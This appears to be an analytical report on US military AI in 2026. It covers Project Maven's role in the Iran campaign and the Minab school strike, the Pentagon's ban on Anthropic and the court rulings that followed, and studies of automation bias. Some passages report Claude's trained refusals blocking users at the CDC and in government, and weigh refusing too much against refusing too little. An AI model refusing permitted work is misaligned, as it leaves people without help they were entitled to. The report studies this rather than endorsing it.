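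Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid AI adoption. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that Trump demanded assurance without naming an office to provide it or directing any money to it. They are largely right, but Trump did require the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by October 3. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline for new models to Trump, but he wrote only "without delay," and Hegseth set the 30-day deadline.

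But running a testing method on every new version of a model is a much bigger job than writing the method, and no office clearly has that job. The nearest candidate, the Responsible AI Division, began to build clearer testing processes in the spring and then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Trump also called for an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money. Even if officials met the October deadline, a standard way to test models would come almost nine months after Hegseth's order to deploy them within 30 days. Officials can follow both memorandums only if testing becomes about as fast as deployment.

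When officials can't follow the orders for both speed and controllability, they have to choose which to neglect. Superiors see speed figures every month, so delays are obvious, but nobody reports a monthly figure for controllability. Trump has at least given auditors and Congress a written standard, and they can ask whether a particular system meets it.

One assurance clause could make faulty models harder to stop. Trump wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would keep soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of a mission and prevent companies from quietly replacing the version that testers evaluated. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't withdraw the model on its own. The Pentagon would have to act on the company's warning,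 possibly separately on each service's network.

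## Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran

Seven weeks after Hegseth signed the AI strategy, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. Its planners relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, the main software to come out of Project Maven. The project was almost nine years old by then and the software had tens of thousands of users, so the Pentagon does not appear to have rushed it into use. It is less clear whether the Pentagon checked Maven's output more carefully as it came to depend on the software.

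### From drone video to a program of record

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with a glut of drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock, and nobody watched some of the footage. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project with a team of about 45 people, by Cameron Stanley's count. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main company involved, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

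The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the project until 2022, when the Biden administration divided it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, took over the models that recognize objects. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licenses to the Maven Smart System and managed the parts that work with text. None of these offices is a military service, which probably helped Maven because no service had to give up aircraft or ships to pay for it.

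At least one important skeptic also came to support Maven. LLMBase, a website that summarizes AI news, recounts that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth once challenged Cukor over whether Maven was "skipping crucial steps in the targeting process." By September 2024 Whitworth was head of the geospatial agency and called Maven its "marquee targeting program." He may have changed his mind because the software had improved, but he was also now responsible for part of it.

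Exercises at XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 did the most for Maven's reputation. In them, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Combatant command headquarters around the world have since adopted Maven and similar tools, according to CSET, a Georgetown research center. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced a license for every Marine (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and on that basis CSIS estimates that it has reached about 80,000.

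On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, with the Army managing future contracts. He also moved all oversight of the software to the Chief Digital and AI Office, Dataconomy reported. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. AI tools usually lose their funding when development ends, but Maven avoided this largely because so many commands were already using it. Feinberg had probably been planning the change for some time, but he signed the memo nine days into the war without waiting to see how Maven had performed, and before investigators had finished studying the worst mistake of the campaign.

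### From sensor to strike

At Central Command in 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognize objects from labeled pictures, then search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A person is supposed to check each label.

The user then picks a target on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine separate systems. Cukor, now retired, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

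Some of the most important steps in a strike depend on people. Kane and Chaudhry explain that Pentagon doctrine requires someone to positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and weigh it against military necessity. A lawyer must then review the strike before a commander approves it. Maven can bring the evidence together faster, but lawyers still have limited time to review it.

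Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, parts of Palantir's software can complete the connection from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. Weapons used this way would normally be exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, so the quality of that single approval is especially important.

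### What a language model adds

Palantir has connected Maven to large language models, which can read intelligence reports that computer vision can't. Users can now ask questions in ordinary English, summarize documents they upload and build assistants for routine tasks. A former technology chief for Maven at the geospatial agency said the models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Another use is helping staff apply the rules on which intelligence they can share with allies, which is notoriously slow work.

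An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven* that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test supports the fiftyfold gain these figures imply.

During the war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, although Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to flag points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the system at the center of Central Command's decisions, since it is one part of Maven. The narrower description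 seems more likely, because it fits what Palantir's tools do. But how much a point of interest differs from a target depends on how much work an officer does to turn one into the other.

### Where the strike figures come from

Central Command gave the figures of 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity. At a conference in May, Stanley gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days and said the operation had "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Reporters often describe the 13,000 targets as 13,000 strikes, but one target can require several missiles.

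Both figures come from the side that did the bombing, but they fit an outside estimate fairly well. A total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day, or about 325 excluding the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That is roughly the pace of Israel's first five weeks in Gaza.

It is harder to tell how much of this Maven made possible. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that a military without Maven had managed several hundred targets a day. The two comparisons can both be true only if they measure different things. The exercises at XVIII Airborne Corps suggest that Maven's clearest advantage is reducing the number of staff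 needed. The number of targets an air force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft, missiles and fuel.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. No official has said how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found. Armed forces usually prepare the target list for the first day long before a war, and at least one entry on the list for this campaign was years old.

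Project Maven also advertises 5,000 targets in a single day, the same figure officials at XVIII Airborne Corps had hoped to reach. The figure seems to describe how many targets the system can process, because if the US had struck 5,000 on any one day, too few would have remained for the pace CSIS estimated.

The Pentagon released figures showing that during the campaign, Maven's use rose 38 percent month to month on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Spread evenly across 80,000 users, that would be 250,000 tokens each, about as much as a very heavy user of a commercial model uses in a day. More likely, a minority of users, or automated agents working for them, accounted for most of it. The figures show that staff badly wanted the tool in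 a real war, when nobody had time for software that got in the way. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the work produced, and neither it nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor on how well Maven had performed.

### The last public accuracy test

The most recent public test of Maven's accuracy dates from 2024. In evaluations at XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in poor conditions, such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year and Air Force Times cites. Camouflage causes similar trouble in Ukraine, where a drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets.

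These numbers are old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven may now be better than the analysts. But in August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public result, and none seems to have appeared since. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but its evidence is about speed and staffing rather than accuracy.

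The 60 percent score from 2024 measured how well Maven identified objects, and analysts were supposed to check the results before anyone fired. So even then it didn't mean that 40 percent of strikes would hit the wrong thing. A single score also combines missed targets with false ones. Overlooking a tank leaves the enemy with it, but labeling a bus as a tank may get civilians killed, so commanders would need a separate rate for each error.

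Kane and Chaudhry go further and say that no one inside or outside the program knows how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, though they can't be sure about insiders because the program's records are classified. They also make the more modest claim that the department has no independent way to measure Maven's accuracy. That is a serious criticism of a system that intelligence officials want to use to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour.

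### Minutes per target

A hypothetical example, with numbers that don't describe Central Command, shows why accuracy matters more as output rises. Suppose 50 analysts each spend ten hours a day reviewing proposed targets, for a total of 30,000 minutes, and one analyst reviews each target. Suppose 5 percent of the proposed targets are wrong, and an analyst with half an hour catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. For the last column, assume that this share falls to 60 percent with 12 minutes and 40 percent with six.

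| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong targets proposed | Missed, if analysts still catch 80% | Missed, if hurry lowers the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 12 | 125 | 25 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 250 | 50 | 150 |

Output rises fivefold, but the number of wrong targets that get through rises fifteenfold. The commander could hold misses to 50 a day by hiring another 200 analysts, but that would give up much of the saving in staff. Better software would also help, but if analysts still caught only 40 percent of the wrong proposals, the share of proposals that are wrong would have to fall from 5 percent to about a third of 1 percent to bring misses back down to ten a day.

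The example is too pessimistic about fixed targets, such as bases and bunkers, because staff can review them months before a war. The time available on the day matters mostly for targets that move or that analysts have only just found. The example is also too optimistic in assuming that a careful analyst can see the mistake, since an extra 24 minutes won't help if everyone is looking at the same outdated record.

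### What officers and officials say

On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name the systems his command used. By his account, no machine chooses targets and fires by itself, but he didn't say how long a person looked at each target or what information that person had.

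Stanley offered a fuller defense in May. He said that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wanted each to check the other. Software would process the data quickly, and a person would supply context and legal judgment. He has a decent case, because tired analysts watching several screens are prone to error. According to military researchers cited by Sullivan, misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012, before Maven existed. But the argument depends on the person being able to check the machine, and Stanley gave no figures on how often reviewers rejected Maven's output.

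*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by November some former officials thought the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory." Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. Maven isn't to blame for much of that, since it wasn't built to determine whether hitting more targets would win a war. But the number of targets hit is a poor measure of whether Maven helped, just as the number of enemy dead was a poor measure of progress in Vietnam.

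### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, estimates that at least 157 people died, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

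The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some of them may have wanted to protect a program or an office, but their accounts have been fairly consistent.

In March, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the US at fault for the school strike, probably because of outdated targeting data. They thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sources also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI.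 Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and through several layers, according to KEYT.

In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Days earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) had noted that there was still no final accounting of the strike after four months. On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*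 (2026)).

The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation published on September 19. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized its main findings in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Intelligence staff had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database and a newer one, and that the move to the newer one is late.

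The best-supported explanation is that the US military attacked a school because its main records still listed the site as military, although one of its analysts had known for seven years that they were wrong. There is no public evidence that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a base or that Claude invented the target. The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, partly because US databases didn't have the embassy's current address.

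But investigators did not clear Maven entirely, finding that some of Central Command's staff had relied on it too much and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. This is close to automation bias, except that the staff trusted the absence of a warning rather than a wrong answer. Testing how accurately Maven identified tanks and trucks wouldn't have revealed the problem, but an exercise with a few deliberately outdated records might have.

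CNN's sources described warnings that officials ignored, while Bloomberg's described staff who expected warnings from Maven. Both accounts can be true if the alerts came from another program, or if they were so general that officers stopped noticing them. Officers who ignored a warning were hurrying or careless, but those who expected one but never got it had misunderstood their tools.

heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that puts more blame on the software. In that account, Maven took over the wrong classification and passed it into a very fast targeting process without anyone verifying it. No language model was at fault, but the speed of the process made the old error more dangerous. This is plausible for a day with 1,000 targets, though it would be stronger if we knew when officers last reviewed the school's entry. If they approved it months before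 the war, the pace on February 28 made little difference. Lawfare instead blames the Pentagon's whole process for choosing targets, and argues that the presence of AI in that process isn't the problem.

Budget decisions may have contributed too. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, lists staffing cuts among the causes and reports that the Pentagon had gutted its office for protecting civilians. Its headline overstates the findings, since overreliance on AI was only one of several failures.

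The most direct sign of haste in this case is a single word, "expediency", from anonymous sources. Nobody has reported who decided to skip the checks, or whether that person was worried about a deadline, a target quota or the loss of surprise. There is also no evidence that the January strategy influenced the decision.

After the September report, the Pentagon announced a new initiative using AI agents. Some targeting experts hope more automation will prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing each target with Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. That check might well have saved the school and would require few resources. Officers would still need to stop when they see a warning, and if CNN's sources are right, that was already the weak point.

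## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic makes Claude, the language model in Maven when the Iran campaign began. On February 27, 2026, the day before the first strikes, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to lift its ban on the Pentagon using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought the model wasn't reliable enough for those uses, and the Pentagon wanted to make that judgment itself.

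### From a usage policy to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year Anthropic's limits don't seem to have bothered them. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for military customers, who could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. Most of this history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits over the ban.

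In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil website. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. The site opened in December without Claude. On January 9, in his AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

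Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

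Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Trump posted his order the next day at 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Both men gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan notes, US forces reportedly used it to begin operations in Iran.

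The talks continued after the ban. In a memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat," and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On May 1 the department increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its classified networks from one to eight.

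### Who should decide

Hegseth compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles against an enemy, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither can replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander using models from eight suppliers would have to follow eight sets of rules.

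Michael's objection was more practical. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which he considered unworkable in a fight that lasts minutes. Lin described the same exchange as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but the military can't plan around a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

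The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department didn't want mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it very little. But a promise to stay within the law offers limited protection, because Directive 3000.09 is only department policy and a defense secretary can relax it without asking Congress.

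Anthropic's argument about weapons is mainly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote in January that the company based the proposed limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and wasn't questioning the department's military expertise. The Pentagon relies heavily on companies' own tests, so it had reason to take the argument seriously. The comparison with Raytheon is also weaker for a general-purpose model, because a buyer can give Claude a job that nobody has tested it for.

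The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on technical grounds alone. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which better software could fix. But it also worried that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, a problem that grows as the software improves. Whether the law is adequate is a political judgment, and the department has a good case that Congress should make it. Anthropic can reply that a company is free not to sell until Congress does.

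Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits were therefore mostly about whether the government could also punish the company for refusing.

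### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the ban | April 8: refused to block the designation |
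| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found almost nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment.

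*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington thought the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

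Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, so one version of the designation was unlawful and the other was valid. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request. The request was still pending in late November, and no settlement had become public by early December.

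### Written limits and trained refusals

The judges were partly writing about different things. Lin focused on the usage policy, which is a promise by the customer. Anthropic couldn't see what users typed into Claude Gov, the special version the Pentagon used, so the company would probably never have found out if an officer had used it for a forbidden purpose.

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and the model will then tend to decline them wherever it runs, regardless of what anyone has promised. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal during an air-defense engagement could kill people, so the Pentagon had good reason to care about restrictions trained into the model.

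A version of Claude supplied under the department's preferred "any lawful use" clause could still refuse the same requests, because a contract doesn't change how a model behaves. The department would have to find the refusals through testing and then ask for a different model. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test again before approving.

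The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery. This is possible, but any supplier could do the same, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. The risk is a better argument for independent testing than for banning one company.

Some of the replacements are "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Tuning might teach a model military vocabulary, make it refuse less often, or both. A change in refusals would matter more for safety than the wording of a contract, because a model that refuses too little removes a check on a hurried operator. Too many refusals, however, could leave the operator without help when it is most needed.

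### What rivals accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei reportedly told his staff that day that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater," which suggests the agreement included some technical safeguards. He was an angry competitor, so his remark isn't good evidence of how well they work. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

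Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" language, so the companies approved in May presumably accepted it. They may have negotiated other protections, such as limits on where a model can run. The Intercept had to sue to get records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). When contracts are this hard to obtain, a developer's public principles are weak evidence of what it has agreed to.

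### Can a safeguard cost a developer the contract?

Suppose two companies sell models of about the same quality, and one forbids a use that the buyer might want someday. If the buyer insists on few restrictions, the cautious company must drop its limit or lose the sale. If it loses the sale, its limit no longer protects anyone, because the buyer runs the other model. Other developers then have less reason to set limits of their own.

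Much of this happened to Anthropic. The department made its condition explicit, and Anthropic kept two limits and lost the work. In August, Pentagon officials told The New York Times that other frontier models had replaced Claude on close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used the government version. Anthropic had also dropped safeguards under pressure before the ban. The officials said that it first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which months of negotiation cut to two. Some of those pages may have been pointless, and the page count comes only from the Pentagon, but Lin also found that Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions.

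It is less clear whether the last two limits would have hurt Anthropic as much if it had kept quiet. Lin thought the government punished the company for criticizing it in public and might otherwise have made a deal, and Michael's email of March 4 supports that view. If she is right, another developer could conclude that it should refuse quietly, but if the appeals court is right that the contract term was the reason, it could conclude that it should accept the term. Anthropic feared that the ban would cost it much more than one contract, possibly reducing its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

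There is no public evidence that a rival weakened a safeguard because of what happened to Anthropic, or that the Pentagon has used a replacement for either of the forbidden purposes. The dispute was also not the only reason for the move from one supplier to eight. The department had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic in 2025, and Michael later said that relying on a single company had been a mistake. Having several suppliers could also make the military safer, since it can drop a faulty model more easily with another one ready.

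A developer also has more bargaining power when nobody else sells anything as good. In April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. "Panic set in," a former official told The New York Times, because the Pentagon had just barred itself from using it. The National Security Agency got permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones.

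### Taking Claude out

Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from March 5 to remove the company's products from all systems and networks.

That period ended on September 1. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by that date, or risk all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they didn't have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the department-wide ban was absolute. The Air Force warned that its instructions could change again depending on the litigation, so the reversal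 doesn't necessarily mean that removal was technically too hard.

Trade associations told Lin that contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude, and that some would have to reengineer what they sold to the government. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it doesn't depend on a single language model for any part of its work.

The Pentagon's progress is also hard to judge. Officials said in August that they had almost finished replacing Anthropic's tools and that Maven no longer used any of them. But on September 11, two weeks after Trump's six-month deadline, Vincent reported that the department was still preparing to move the last classified work by October.

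The department could have stopped using Claude much sooner if, like the Treasury, it had been willing to let some work stop. At the start of a war, it evidently preferred to keep a supplier it had just called a threat to national security. If it had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude that week, commanders would have faced a similar choice between keeping the model and working without it until a replacement was ready.

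## Experiments and surveys on trust in military AI

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough for certain jobs. Safety also depends on the officers and analysts who use such a model, because a flawed tool does much less harm if they catch its mistakes. They can err through automation bias or through algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

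Researchers have looked for both problems with experiments and surveys, which don't always measure the same thing. Trust is a belief that a tool will work as expected, while reliance is behavior, such as acting on the tool's output without checking it. People can rely on a tool they don't trust, just as a traveler who distrusts an airline will still board the plane if it's the only flight home.

### The aircraft test

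Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on a few features of its shape. They practiced five times with no time limit and were told after each try whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the plane hidden.

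After participants answered, a supposed teammate usually offered advice. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as having had either "extensive testing and training" or only some. They also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but they preferred a half-trained AI to a half-trained human. Hearing that the AI had been thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, a weak response to information that should matter a great deal.

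Horowitz and Kahn focused on how reliance varied with a person's background in AI, which they scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 percent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the researchers are right, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers more likely to rely on it too much.

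The fall at the top of the range is less certain than the rise because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since it is sensible to switch when the advice is right. There is better evidence that background in AI helps among people who did badly during practice. As their background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

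The test was also harder than it sounds. Participants got 53 percent of the answers right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to a teammate who supposedly knew better. But if the researchers divided right and wrong advice evenly, the teammate was no more accurate than guessing. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a description of a tool, but not how they treat one they have watched succeed or fail for months.

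### From civilians to cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were a fair substitute for soldiers because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The assumption did not hold up well when they later tested it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the original experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25.

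| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't follow right AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often automation bias occurred, because they include trials in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, civilians followed it almost one time in five and cadets about one time in twelve. These estimates adjust for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex.

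Cadets also responded more sensibly to information about testing. They switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested teammate and 4.6 percent for one still in training. Whether the teammate was a human or an AI made no significant difference. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed.

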